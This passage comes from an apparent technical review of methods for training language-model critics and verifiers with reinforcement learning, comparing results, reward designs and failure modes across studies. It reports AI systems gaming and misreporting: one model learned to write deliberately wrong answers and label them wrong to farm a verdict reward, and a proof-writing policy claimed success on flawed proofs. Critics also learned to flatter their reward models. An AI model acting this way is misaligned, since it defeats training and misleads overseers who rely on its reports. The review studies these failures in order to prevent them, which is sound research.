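Because the factors are multiplied, a critique with the right score but an entirely invented flaw now gets a reward of 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, instead of the 1 it got before. The second model also has an easier task than the critic, since it only has to check a specific claim, not search a whole proof for an unknown mistake.

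The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the critic may partly have learned to write what that model scores highly. The check also covers only the problems that the critic reports, so a critique that names one of two fatal errors can still earn full marks.

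Kong and colleagues tested whether grading the explanation helps the verdict. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model with GRPO, first on verdicts alone and then on a reward that also graded its reasons against the experts' notes. They then improved the training data in two steps. These are the results on 94 proofs held out from training, counting only the verdicts:

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
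|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| The same, with more hard proofs, mostly invalid | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| The same, with repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |

Rewarding reasons worked better than rewarding verdicts, but the test was so small that the 4.8-point gain in rejections amounts to fewer than five proofs. Balancing the data helped much more. Models repaired faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, which added about 1,200 valid examples and raised the F1 score by nearly 13 points.

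Another approach is to make invented problems easier to spot. Yu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation*, warn that a verifier rewarded for finding errors may write persuasive but poorly supported objections. Their critic checks tax forms line by line, and it must either stay silent or give a claim, an argument and evidence, such as the figures that should add up to the entry. But the critic gets a reward for objecting whenever the entry is wrong, whatever evidence it gives. The format therefore helps a reader catch baseless objections but gives the critic no incentive to avoid them.

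### Comparing critiques with key points from people

A critic that compares two answers and picks the better one will be right half the time by guessing, so the verdict is especially weak evidence about its reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained such a critic on 60,000 pairs of answers, of which only 12,000 came with a critique written by a person. A stronger model turned each human critique into a list of key points. One helper model then learned to write a list like that for any pair of answers. Another learned to label each point as matched, missing or incorrect, depending on whether the critic's text covers it properly, leaves it out or gets it wrong. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of points in these three groups, the critique's score is

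$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. A critique that covers three of five points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had omitted both, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75. But the formula counts only points on the list, so an invented flaw that contradicts none of them does not lower the score, whereas the DeepSeek check would examine that flaw directly.

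The critic earns 0 for picking the wrong answer and $1 + \lambda q$ for picking the right one, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the key points. It gets no credit for good points when it picks the wrong answer, because such credit could teach it to list points without judging the answers. When every critique in a GRPO group picks the wrong answer, the program shows the critic which points one of those critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the right choice, and lets it try again. A successful retry replaces the failed critique, which gives the group a training signal.

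The helper that writes the lists also keeps training. It gets a higher reward when its key points rank critiques with the right choice above those with the wrong one, which extends the method to the 48,000 pairs without human critiques. The table shows what each part contributed with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks. A critique counts as unreliable if its choice was right but GPT-5.5 judged that it matched no more than half of the human critique's main arguments.

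| Version | Accuracy | Unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No reward for key points | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| No retries | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| Key points used only where a human critique exists | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| List-writing helper frozen after its first training | 66.7% | 23.0% |

Ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the right choice and uses no key points, reached 67.4%, slightly higher than the critic trained with the helper frozen. A developer who can't keep the lists of key points good may therefore be better off without them. The measure of unreliability also counts a valid point against the critic if the human reviewer didn't think of it. Still, two other models improved their answers more when revising with this critic's comments than with those from the competing methods, which is evidence that the critiques became more useful in practice.

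### Tasks with no checkable answer

A short story has no answer key, so even the verdict becomes a matter of opinion. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three ways to reward a critic of creative writing and research reports. In each case the model gpt-oss-120B acted as judge:

- **Critique quality.** The judge reads the critique but not the revision, and rates it on six criteria, such as how specific it is and how faithful to the text.
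- **Improvement.** The judge compares the original answer with the revision without seeing the critique, and gives 1, 0.5 or 0.
- **Joint score.** The judge sees everything and gives a score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique found a real weakness, the policy acted on it, and that particular weakness got better.

Rating critiques on their own can favor good advice that is too hard for the policy to follow. For one martial-arts story, a 32-billion-parameter critic recommended a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's story and the climax. The judge rated this critique 9.00 and a smaller critic's 8.33. But the 8-billion-parameter policy carried out only scattered parts of the redesign, and the judge gave it 3.50 for following the advice, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's simpler suggestions.

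Rewarding improvement alone has the opposite weakness, because a policy may improve its answer regardless of what the critic wrote. To measure this, the team had one policy, Qwen3-8B, revise the same answers using different feedback. The original answers averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a writing test scored by a separate evaluator.

| Feedback | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice every time | 1.01 |
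| A critique of some other answer | 0.55 |
| Critique by gpt-oss-120B, not trained as a critic | 1.49 |
| Critic trained on critique quality | 1.90 |
| Critic trained on improvement | 2.11 |
| Critic trained on the joint score | 2.78 |

About a third of the best result could be achieved without any critique. The rest depended on the critique's content, since the same critic's comments helped least when the team shuffled them among the answers.

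The reason the joint score did best is less certain. GRPO compares four critiques of the same answer, so the average benefit of a second attempt cancels out under any of these rewards. Luck in each revision doesn't cancel out, but a judge that sees the critique can withhold credit for an improvement the critique didn't cause. The improvement reward also has only three possible values, so the four critiques will often tie and give the critic no training signal. The joint score may have done best partly because its finer scale produces fewer ties.

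The lead also shrank when the team trained the policy to prefer the revisions to its original answers. WritingBench scores were then 75.18 with the critique-quality critic, 75.63 with the improvement critic and 75.96 with the joint one. The joint reward came first on all six measures in the study, though sometimes by very little.

All of this depends on the judge. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 critiques and revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. It shared a top choice with the original judge for 89.5% of the prompts, though ties make this more likely. When both preferred one of two candidates, they agreed 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is decent agreement, but the critiques came from a model that hadn't yet trained against the judge. Reward models tend to fail later, once the policy has learned to produce what they overrate, and two language models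 may overrate the same things.

People compared final answers to 50 prompts from two policies, one trained with the joint-score critic and the other with gpt-oss-120B's critiques. They preferred the first policy's answer in 35 cases and the second's in 7. This supports training a critic, but people did not compare the three rewards, so the ranking among them relies on models' judgments.

### Training the critic alongside the policy

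A critic learns from the mistakes its policy makes at the time, and those mistakes change as the policy improves. An out-of-date critic is still useful, but noticeably less so. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch by training three identical critics for different policies, then using each to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B itself raised the writing score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained for a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family and 2.29 for the one trained for a small Llama model.

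They then alternated for three rounds between updating the critic against the current policy and updating the policy with the new critic's help. With the same total number of training examples, this raised the final score from 75.96 to 76.72. People preferred the result to the fixed critic's in 36 of 50 cases and preferred the fixed critic's in 5.

Shao and colleagues had a harder problem, because each new batch of proofs needs new expert scores, so they automated the scoring. The critic analyses each proof many times, and the second model checks every analysis that reports a problem. If it confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof gets a 1. They send unclear cases to experts or discard them. This procedure completely replaced the experts in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed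 well with expert judgment in spot checks.

**ExecuCritic.** For code, tests can label every new program at once, so the two models can train together at each step. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, used one frozen base model with two small sets of added weights, one for the coder and one for the critic. The coder writes eight programs for a problem, the tests mark each as passing or failing, and the critic writes a critique and a verdict for each. The coder's advantage for program $i$ is

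$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i.$$

Here $A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage from the tests, and $S_i$ is the critic's score, measured against the group in the same way. The factor $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results within the group, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The critic's score can separate two failing programs that the tests treat as equal, but its weight depends on how well the critic's scores correlate with the test results on that problem. Over all programs, the correlation rose from 0.18 at the start of joint training to 0.71 at the end, so the critic's influence grew. But if all eight programs fail, the tests give no ranking and the correlation is undefined, so the critic can't safely guide the coder on the problems where tests help least.

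The critic learns to predict the test result, to score passing programs clearly above failing ones, and to name the kind of failure that the sandbox recorded. Comparing the named failure with the sandbox's record is an easy way to check the critic's explanation. For example, a critic that said the interval bug caused a crash would earn less reward, because the sandbox would have recorded a wrong output.

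| Version, with Qwen3-8B | Six programming benchmarks | Real GitHub issues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 44.9% | 14.6% |
| ExecuCritic | 48.3% | 18.3% |
| Critic's scores not used to train the coder | 45.2% | 15.0% |
| Critic trusted equally on every problem | 46.0% | 15.8% |
| Critic trained first, then the coder | 46.2% | 15.9% |
| One round of attempts at test time instead of three | 46.9% | 16.8% |

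Training the critic first and the coder afterwards lowered the result by about two points, which fits the idea that a critic becomes outdated as the coder changes. Better training explains only part of the headline gain of 3.4 points. When the first programs fail, the finished system feeds the critique back to the coder and tries again, and these retries appear to account for 1.4 points (last row). The critic also saved computing time by choosing which programs to run, which reduced test runs per solved GitHub issue from 18.6 to 10.7.

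**Second-order rollout.** A single model can also learn both jobs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, have the model write five answers to a question, which is the usual first-order rollout, and later five critiques of a given answer, which is the second-order one. From each question they keep one right and one wrong answer for criticism, and drop the question if all the answers are right or all are wrong. A right answer earns 1 and a right verdict earns 0.7, and one update covers both. These are averages over five maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B:

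| Trained to write | Problems solved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, after a short stage of imitation | 41.6% | – |
| Critiques | 48.3% | 73.8% |
| Answers | 56.7% | – |
| Both | 59.3% | 78.6% |

Training on both tasks improved performance on each, and two smaller models showed the same pattern. The combined training used the same questions but more computation, and it converged more slowly. When the team picked the answers to critique at random, most were wrong, and the two scores fell to 57.3% and 74.9%.

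Yang and colleagues also found that critiques could reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, so they had the model revise its answer after each critique and added a second reward if the revision was correct. This reward was 0.7 if the critique had rejected the original answer, the same as for a right verdict, but only 0.1 if the critique had approved it. The change improved both skills, even with one revision per critique.

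### What learning to verify does for problem solving

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* takes the idea further by training models only to judge their own answers, then testing how well they solve problems. It compares this with ordinary training on solving problems, using the same 17,000 maths problems and 1,000 steps for each. The last column shows a third version that alternates between the two.

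| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to verify | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Models trained only to verify solutions could solve about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and they wrote much less. The 7-billion-parameter verifier used about 1,150 tokens per problem, compared with 4,460 for the model trained to solve. The researchers think the verifier had learned to detect when a solution was going wrong, and so skipped much needless rechecking. When they gave it half-finished solutions with planted mistakes, it recovered more often than the model trained to solve.

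This comparison makes training to verify look slightly better than it should, because training to solve brought little improvement here. On one set of 500 competition problems, with a majority vote over several answers, the smallest model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to verify. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, training on answers brought large gains, and training on critiques alone did much worse. Yang and colleagues started from base models, whereas the models here had already been tuned to follow instructions, which may explain the difference.

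But learning to solve problems doesn't reliably make a model better at verifying solutions, so a developer can't assume that a policy will become a better critic as it gets better at solving problems. Learning to solve changed the three models' accuracy in judging another model's solutions by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, while learning to verify raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points.

The two studies also got different results when combining the skills. Mixing both in every update worked well for Yang and colleagues, but in this study it lowered the largest model's score from 38.9% to 37.2%, and alternating between them worked better.

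### Shared blind spots

If a critic and a policy are trained together and neither recognises a certain kind of error, the critic approves it, the policy is rewarded for it, and the error spreads. *Checking the Checkers* explains why this is worse than random mistakes. If a checker approves 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones at random, the training signal falls to 70% of its strength but still favours right answers. The policy can't learn to exploit mistakes unless they follow a pattern.

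Automatic labelling could make such a pattern permanent. If the DeepSeek critic finds a certain flaw in 5% of its attempts, the chance that 64 attempts all miss it is less than 4%. But if the critic never finds the flaw, the proof gets a perfect score however many attempts are made, and the critic then trains on that label.

The clearest failure so far came from the second-order rollout experiments, in a version that trained only on critiques of the model's own latest answers. The model learned to write wrong answers and label them all wrong, which earned the verdict reward every time. Dropping questions with no right answers should have removed the benefit of doing this, so that version may have run without the filter. The problem didn't appear when the model also earned rewards for right answers. Because the verdicts were correct, the model was exploiting the reward rather than missing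 errors.

Shao and colleagues found that when their policy wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate critic easily found flaws. They made the assessment part of the policy's reward, with a weight of 0.24 against 0.76 for the proof. A policy that submits a fatally flawed proof and calls it perfect gets no reward, while one that describes the flaws accurately gets 0.24. But the critic and its checking model determine what counts as accurate, so the policy learns to match their assessments even when they miss flaws.

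The best evidence that the model's critiques stayed accurate through this loop comes from mathematicians who graded the final model's proofs for three competitions. They gave it full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and on the other problems the model had usually identified the real gaps. So after several rounds of joint training, two of them without human labels, its judgment still matched the experts' on problems of this kind.

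A model that is good at avoiding an error may still fail to spot it. Reasoning and structural errors made up 30% of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, but 88% of the invalid proofs it wrongly accepted. The proofs it judged came from many models, so part of the gap reflects what those models got wrong. Even so, a developer can't infer which errors a model will miss as a critic from the errors it makes as a policy.

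Cao and He saw no sign of the coder exploiting the critic, which they attribute to the tests, since neither model can influence them. But the tests protect only against the bugs they cover, and both models learn to treat a program with an untested bug as correct.

None of these experiments measured whether a critic and a policy miss more of the same errors after training together. To test this, a developer could have people label some of the policy's wrong answers at several points in training. The developer could then compare how many of them the joint critic misses with how many are missed by a critic trained separately, starting from a different base model. If the joint critic misses more and the gap grows as training goes on, the joint critic and the policy are probably learning to miss the same errors.

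## Choosing between the three methods

"Human feedback with PPO" and "checkable rewards with GRPO" each combine two separate decisions. The first is where the reward comes from, which can be a model that predicts people's judgments or a program that checks a result. The second is which algorithm uses that reward to update the critic. PPO and GRPO both need only a number for each critique, so either can use rewards from either source.

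OpenAI paired a learned reward with PPO for CriticGPT, and CTRL paired checked results with GRPO. The other two pairings also work. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a maths critic with ordinary PPO and a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Its accuracy in judging answers to problems from the 2024 AIME competition rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. It overtook OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 80.9%, in fewer than 20 training steps. The 94.5% figure is slightly inflated, because Shi and Jin used the same problems to decide which version of the critic to keep. On the 2025 problems, a majority vote over many verdicts was right about 96% of the time. Kim and colleagues used the remaining pairing, GRPO with scores from a model judge.

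| Source of the reward | With PPO | With GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| A model's judgment | CriticGPT | Critics of stories and research reports |
| A checked result | Heimdall | CTRL, RefCritic |

A developer can also use both kinds of reward in one training run. For critics that compare two answers, Wang and colleagues combined the usual reward for picking the better answer with a learned score for how closely the critique resembles human ones. Bai and colleagues switched between the two sources while training a model to propose changes to machine-learning programs. Their critic judged each proposal 16 times. If at least 13 verdicts agreed, the majority verdict set the reward; otherwise, they ran the program and used the result. Only 36% of proposals needed a run, so 10,000 runs were enough for about 110 training steps instead of 40. The smaller of their two proposer models scored 25.2 on a set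 of research tasks, compared with 19.6 for one trained by running every proposal.

### What each method requires

The table describes the usual versions of the three methods.

| | Fine-tuning on critiques | Reward model with PPO | Outcome reward with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needs** | Written critiques | Human comparisons of critiques | Answers or programs that software can check |
| **Labour** | Small if a model writes the critiques, very large if experts do | Large, and it recurs as the critic's output changes | Small once a clean answer key or set of tests exists |
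| **Computation** | Lowest: a few passes over fixed text | High: four networks, and new critiques at every step | High: several new critiques of each answer, plus a revision of each if repairs count |
| **Typical failures** | Fluent critiques with vague or wrong diagnoses; no lesson from bad critiques | Critiques that please raters or exploit the reward model's mistakes | Right verdicts for wrong reasons; the same verdict every time; no signal when all rewards in a group are equal |

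The first two methods are usually limited by the human work they need, and the third by computation. Xie and colleagues object that critics such as CriticGPT rely heavily on human annotation, which is hard to scale. But reinforcement learning without human annotation can require a lot of computation. Hu and Chong used about 1,900 chip-hours to fine-tune their critic of coding agents and about 68,000 for GRPO, on somewhat different chips. Fine-tuning added 9 points of accuracy and GRPO added 12. Their inputs were unusually long, however. Xi and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on short maths solutions and ran all their experiments on eight GPUs.

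### One direct comparison

Xi and colleagues trained critics with each algorithm on the same maths problems. They first fine-tuned a critic on 6,000 critiques, then improved it in one of four ways. Repeated filtered fine-tuning is rejection sampling that keeps only critiques leading to a correct revision. The PPO and GRPO versions used rewards based on the revised answers. The two-stage method, Critique-RL, rewards verdicts first and then verdicts and repairs together. These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and critic:

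| Training | MATH, after revision | GSM8K, after revision | AQuA, after revision | MATH, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 51.84 | 78.77 | 59.45 | 67.59 |
| Repeated filtered fine-tuning | 54.06 | 80.52 | 57.87 | 69.71 |
| PPO | 52.34 | 80.82 | 63.39 | 68.03 |
| GRPO | 53.86 | 81.35 | 64.96 | 71.42 |
| Two-stage method | 58.40 | 87.72 | 65.75 | 85.20 |

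The PPO critic learned from checked answers, like the others, so its row tests PPO as an algorithm, not the use of human comparisons. GRPO did slightly better. With the 3-billion-parameter model included, GRPO scored higher than PPO on all six combinations of model and test set, by an average of 1.3 points.

The two-stage method beat GRPO by an average of 3.8 points over the same six combinations, about three times as much. The two methods differ in rewards, algorithm (RLOO instead of GRPO) and number of training stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. The verdict reward is the most likely cause. When Xi and colleagues dropped the first stage and trained the smaller critic on both rewards together, its verdicts on MATH were still 79.7% accurate, compared with 69.3% for GRPO. RLOO's advantage estimates differ from GRPO's mainly in scale, which seems unlikely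 to explain a ten-point difference.

In a harder test, the critics judged a stronger policy, a reasoning model that answered 84.6% of 500 MATH problems correctly. The choice of training method greatly affected the accuracy of their verdicts but had little effect on the policy's accuracy after revision. A critic that approved every answer would have scored 84.6%, so the verdicts of the fine-tuned critic (83.4%) and the PPO and GRPO critics (both 84.8%) were practically useless for this policy. The two-stage critic scored 93.0%, but revision with its critiques raised the policy's accuracy only to 86.6%, less than a point higher than revision with the PPO or GRPO critics' critiques.

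GRPO and filtered fine-tuning nearly tied on MATH, which may interest developers with little computing power. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which compares the two approaches for training problem solvers, cites two earlier studies in which filtered fine-tuning on a model's current output came close to GRPO. The AQuA results suggest a possible drawback, since the 7-billion-parameter policy did worse with either fine-tuned critic than with no critic. Filtering only discards a critique that spoils a right answer, whereas reinforcement learning makes the critic less likely to produce it. However, AQuA is a small test, and filtered fine-tuning did no harm there with the 3-billion-parameter model.

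### Why PPO failed in CTRL

Xie and colleagues originally planned to train their code critic with PPO but dropped it because the value network's predictions were unstable. The network has to estimate the value of unfinished critiques, but a critique's quality depends on several things, including whether it is accurate, complete and constructive. For example, a critique of the interval-merging function might identify the shortened interval in its second sentence and recommend a useless fix in its last. When the repair fails, the network has to determine which sentence was responsible.

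The repair reward makes this harder because it depends on what the policy happens to write next. Suppose a critique leads to working code 30% of the time. The best prediction of its reward is 0.3, but the actual reward is always 0 or 1, so even a perfect value network is wrong by 0.3 or 0.7 every time. GRPO's rewards contain the same noise, but GRPO compares the critiques' rewards directly instead of training a second network to predict them.

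The verdict reward has no such randomness, since the answer and the finished critique determine it. That may be why PPO worked so well for Shi and Jin, but this is only a plausible guess because their reasoning model also differed from CTRL's in other ways. Xie and colleagues support their account with a graph of the value network's average prediction and don't report how well their PPO critic performed. Their experience is a good reason to avoid PPO with a repair reward, but not much of a reason to abandon it where it already works with a verdict or learned reward.

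### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Most developers use both imitation and reinforcement learning, starting with imitation. This is partly because the program that assigns rewards must be able to find the verdict in the critic's output. When Yang and colleagues trained their table-reading critic by reinforcement learning alone, it produced malformed output, such as repeated tags around its judgment, even though the starting model was already good at following instructions. They fixed the problem by fine-tuning on 2,000 examples before using 5,712 for reinforcement learning.

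Hu and Chong's starting model ignored the required format in 9.6% of its responses. Fine-tuning on only 8.7% of their training data eliminated the problem. For this stage, GPT-5.5 wrote critiques by comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, and Hu and Chong then adapted each critique to cover one attempt. For the remaining data, about 109,000 attempts, they needed only test results.

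They leave open whether reinforcement learning alone would be enough, and plan to test it. Their figures suggest that it would have started very slowly. Before training, the model recognised only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts in the test set. At that rate, at most 3% of groups of eight critiques of a failed attempt would contain a correct rejection. In the other groups, every critique would earn the same reward, so the model would learn nothing about failure from GRPO. It would have learned something from successful attempts, where well-formed approvals would earn more than malformed responses, but this would have strengthened its habit of approving everything.

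Heimdall needed no fine-tuning on critiques. It started from a reasoning model, and its only required output was a 1 or a 0 on the last line. A developer can find out in an afternoon whether a model needs this fine-tuning first by sampling a few hundred critiques, then checking whether they follow the format and whether critiques of the same answer include both verdicts.

Bai and colleagues measured what each stage contributed to their critics of machine-learning ideas. The first used about 11,000 critiques by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the second about 15,700 proposals with known results but no critiques. Accuracy here means correctly predicting whether a proposed change would improve the program:

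| Critic | Before training | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 49.9% | 62.4% | 66.7% |
| 35 billion parameters | 49.9% | 65.4% | 68.5% |

About 58% of the proposals in the fine-tuning data were improvements, so if the test had a similar mix, always predicting an improvement would score about 58%. On that assumption, GRPO roughly doubled the smaller critic's lead over this baseline, from 4 points to 8. Some of the gain may have come from the additional data rather than from GRPO, since the team didn't try using that data for more fine-tuning.

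The format taught in the first stage was crucial in the second. The successful critics had to compare the old and proposed programs on every item in a list of criteria for the task, though they could decide how much each criterion mattered. A version of the smaller critic that had no set way to reason was nearly as accurate after fine-tuning, at 61.0%, but GRPO reduced its accuracy to 49.1%. Its analyses had become shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts. The team also discarded almost 10,000 of its roughly 25,000 examples to get equal numbers of improvements, ties and losses, because with unequal numbers GRPO taught the critic to always give the most common verdict.

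GRPO may also be a poor choice when new results arrive only a few at a time. Bai and colleagues kept training both critics during use, as each search for a better program produced results. Updating with GRPO led to better final programs in four of eight cases, while a form of imitation did so in all eight. In the imitation method, a copy of the critic was given the true scores, and the critic learned to match the copy's word-by-word predictions.

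### Competition mathematics

Checked answers are the obvious source of reward here, and the developer should start with the verdict reward. If the starting model already reasons at length and follows the format, the developer can try reinforcement learning straight away. Otherwise, a few thousand written critiques should be enough to begin with. Shi and Jin recommend leaving out problems that the policy always or never solves, because they teach the critic to judge how hard a problem is instead of looking for the mistake. Their critic was noticeably less accurate when its training included those problems.

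If the critic will only choose among finished answers, verdicts are sufficient and the repair reward is unnecessary. Shi and Jin used their critic to choose among a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to the 2025 AIME, which raised the share of problems solved from 54.2% to 70.0% with 16 times the computation. The repair reward is worth adding if the policy will revise its answers and still makes mistakes that the critic can help it fix. GRPO and RLOO are the simplest choices for that stage of training.

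A developer who wants revised answers should also consider training the policy itself. In experiments by Xi and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning on the policy reached 49.8% on MATH, and training a model to correct its own answers reached 56.5%. The two-stage critic reached 58.4% without changing the policy. Its lead over self-correction is small, but a separate critic can also judge answers from other policies. These results are limited to problems with a final answer. Human experts judged that Heimdall found most of the flaws in a set of proofs, though it had trained only on calculations. For a critic that mainly evaluates proofs, I would still want expert scores in the training data.

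### Code with tests

A critic for code needs both stages. The developer can run the tests, have a model write critiques from the results, fine-tune the critic on those critiques and then train it with GRPO. A critic that screens finished work needs the verdict reward and training data with equal numbers of working and failing programs. A critic that guides revisions needs the repair reward as well. CTRL didn't use the verdict reward, but the maths experiments suggest that including it makes the verdicts much more reliable.

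The critic shouldn't be much weaker than the policy. Before any training, Xie and colleagues tried three sizes of critic with three sizes of policy, and let every critic see the test results. On average, critics with 7 billion parameters reduced the number of problems solved by 14%, while critics with 32 billion increased it by 16%. The policies solved few problems, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the team decided from these results to train only the largest size.

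For long records of agents' work, it makes sense to fine-tune first and see how well the critic performs before paying for reinforcement learning. Tests also miss faults that no one wrote a test for, including many security problems. If the critic's main job is to find such faults, a reward based on tests will teach it to ignore them. In that case, planted bugs and human comparisons, which OpenAI used for CriticGPT, are worth their cost.

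### Long open-ended answers

For a story or a research report, the reward has to come from a person's or a model's judgment. A model judge is the cheapest way to get enough scores, and the developer can use them with GRPO, which avoids the extra value network. Kim and colleagues got their best results with a joint score. The judge first gave separate ratings for the critique, how closely the revision followed it, whether the targeted weakness improved, and whether the result still met the original instructions. It then gave an overall score, which served as the reward.

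A larger critic is less promising here than it was for code. When Kim and colleagues replaced an untrained critic with a larger one, the judge rated the critiques more highly, but the revised answers hardly improved. Using a larger model to make the revisions helped considerably. So a developer with a fixed policy should train a critic on that policy's own revisions before trying a larger critic.

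People are still necessary, but they don't have to rate everything. Li and colleagues had human critiques for only a small fraction of their training pairs, but their method still requires knowing which answer in each pair people prefer. If those preferences are missing, I would first pay for a few thousand human comparisons of critiques and check how often the model judge agrees with them. If it agrees often, it can supply the reward; otherwise, the comparisons can be the start of a training set for a reward model.

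## Testing a critic and preparing it for use

A critic can do well on the data it was trained for and still fail in use, so the developer needs several kinds of test data. Each kind answers a different question:

| Test data | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How many known errors the critic finds | The errors may not resemble real ones |
| Natural errors | How many real errors it finds | Somebody has to find them first |
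| Correct answers | How often it raises a false alarm | Some "correct" answers contain unnoticed flaws |
| Answers from unfamiliar policies | Whether its skill carries over | Each new policy needs new labels |

An automatic rule for scoring reports of planted errors can credit false reports and penalize correct ones, even though the developer knows where each error is. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 documents and used a program to match the models' reports to the errors. A report needed two points to count as a detection, and naming the right line earned three, so a report could count even if its explanation was false. A report that matched no planted error counted as a false alarm, even if it correctly described a flaw that was already in the document. Such a rule can make recall look too high and precision too low. Reading a few dozen matched and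 unmatched reports by hand will show how serious the problem is.

Most collections of natural errors contain only mistakes that somebody has already noticed, so they overstate the performance of a critic that misses the same errors people miss. Experts can address this by reading whole answers from start to finish, as they did for ProcessBench. This is expensive, but a few hundred answers are enough to reveal a large gap between a critic's performance on planted errors and on natural ones.

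Testing a critic on correct answers matters more than most papers suggest. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. On a test set that is half right and half wrong, 89% of the answers it flags are wrong. If the policy is right 95% of the time, only 30% of the flagged answers are wrong. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore of little use until the developer recalculates it for the mix of answers the critic will meet. The test set also has to be fairly large, because a critic that flags 3% of correct answers has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100.

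Adding more critics may not help much. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents using simulated patient records. Combining six judges raised the score for telling good actions from bad ones only from 0.81 to 0.85, and the judges mostly made the same mistakes. A model tuned for medicine did worse than its general-purpose counterpart.

For the last kind of test, Xie and colleagues had their code critic, CTRL, review programs by GPT-4o, a stronger policy than the one it had trained with. On CodeContests, one round of critiques repaired about 6% of GPT-4o's failing programs and broke 12% of its working ones. The rates for CTRL's own policy were 5% and 11%, so the skill transferred well to the stronger policy. It transferred less well to other subjects. On JudgeBench, where a critic picks the better of two GPT-4o answers on topics from general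 knowledge to mathematics, CTRL was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A policy's answers also become less familiar to the critic as the policy learns. *Checking the Checkers* concludes from 58 studies that a verifier's mistakes shift as the policy improves, and that its accuracy before the policy is trained is a poor predictor of its reliability during training. So a critic that supplies rewards needs regular retesting on the policy's latest answers.

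### Why spoiled answers matter

Xie and colleagues use a simple model to show what happens when a policy revises its answers repeatedly. Let $a_t$ be the policy's accuracy after $t$ rounds, with $\rho$ and $\sigma$ again the shares of wrong answers repaired and right answers spoiled in each round. Then

$$a_{t+1} = (1-\sigma)\,a_t + \rho\,(1-a_t).$$

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and spoiled answers balance, which happens at

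$$a^* = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \sigma}.$$

Xie and colleagues compare a strong critic with a weak one, both starting from a policy that is right 10% of the time. The strong critic preserves 90% of right answers and repairs 30% of wrong ones, while the weak one preserves 70% and repairs 15%.

| Rounds of revision | Strong critic | Weak critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 36% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 51.6% | 26.3% |
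| 3 | 61.0% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 69.9% | 32.2% |
| Limit | 75% | 33.3% |

A test with a single round and a weak policy hides most of the damage from spoiling, because the policy has few right answers to spoil. Doubling the weak critic's repair rate to 30% would raise its first-round result to 34%, while halving its spoiling rate to 15% would raise it only to 22%. Over repeated rounds, however, both changes lead to the same limit of 50%.

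The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so critiques can make a strong policy worse. If a policy is right 80% of the time, one round with the strong critic lowers its accuracy to 78%, and further rounds take it down towards 75%. Something similar happened on MBPP+, the set of easier programming problems, where CTRL's policy solved 77.8% unaided. After five rounds of critiques by GPT-4o, which had no special training as a critic, the policy solved 74.6%, because the revisions fixed 4.3% of all programs and broke 7.6%.

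The model overestimates the results of long loops because it keeps the two rates constant. Using CTRL's first-round rates on CodeContests, it predicts that the policy will solve 22% of problems after five rounds, but the policy solved 16.2%. The easy repairs probably come first, leaving problems that the policy can't fix whatever feedback it gets. A developer should therefore measure each round separately. Stopping as soon as the critic approves an answer, as CTRL does, also protects correct answers if the critic recognises them.

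### How well current models find errors

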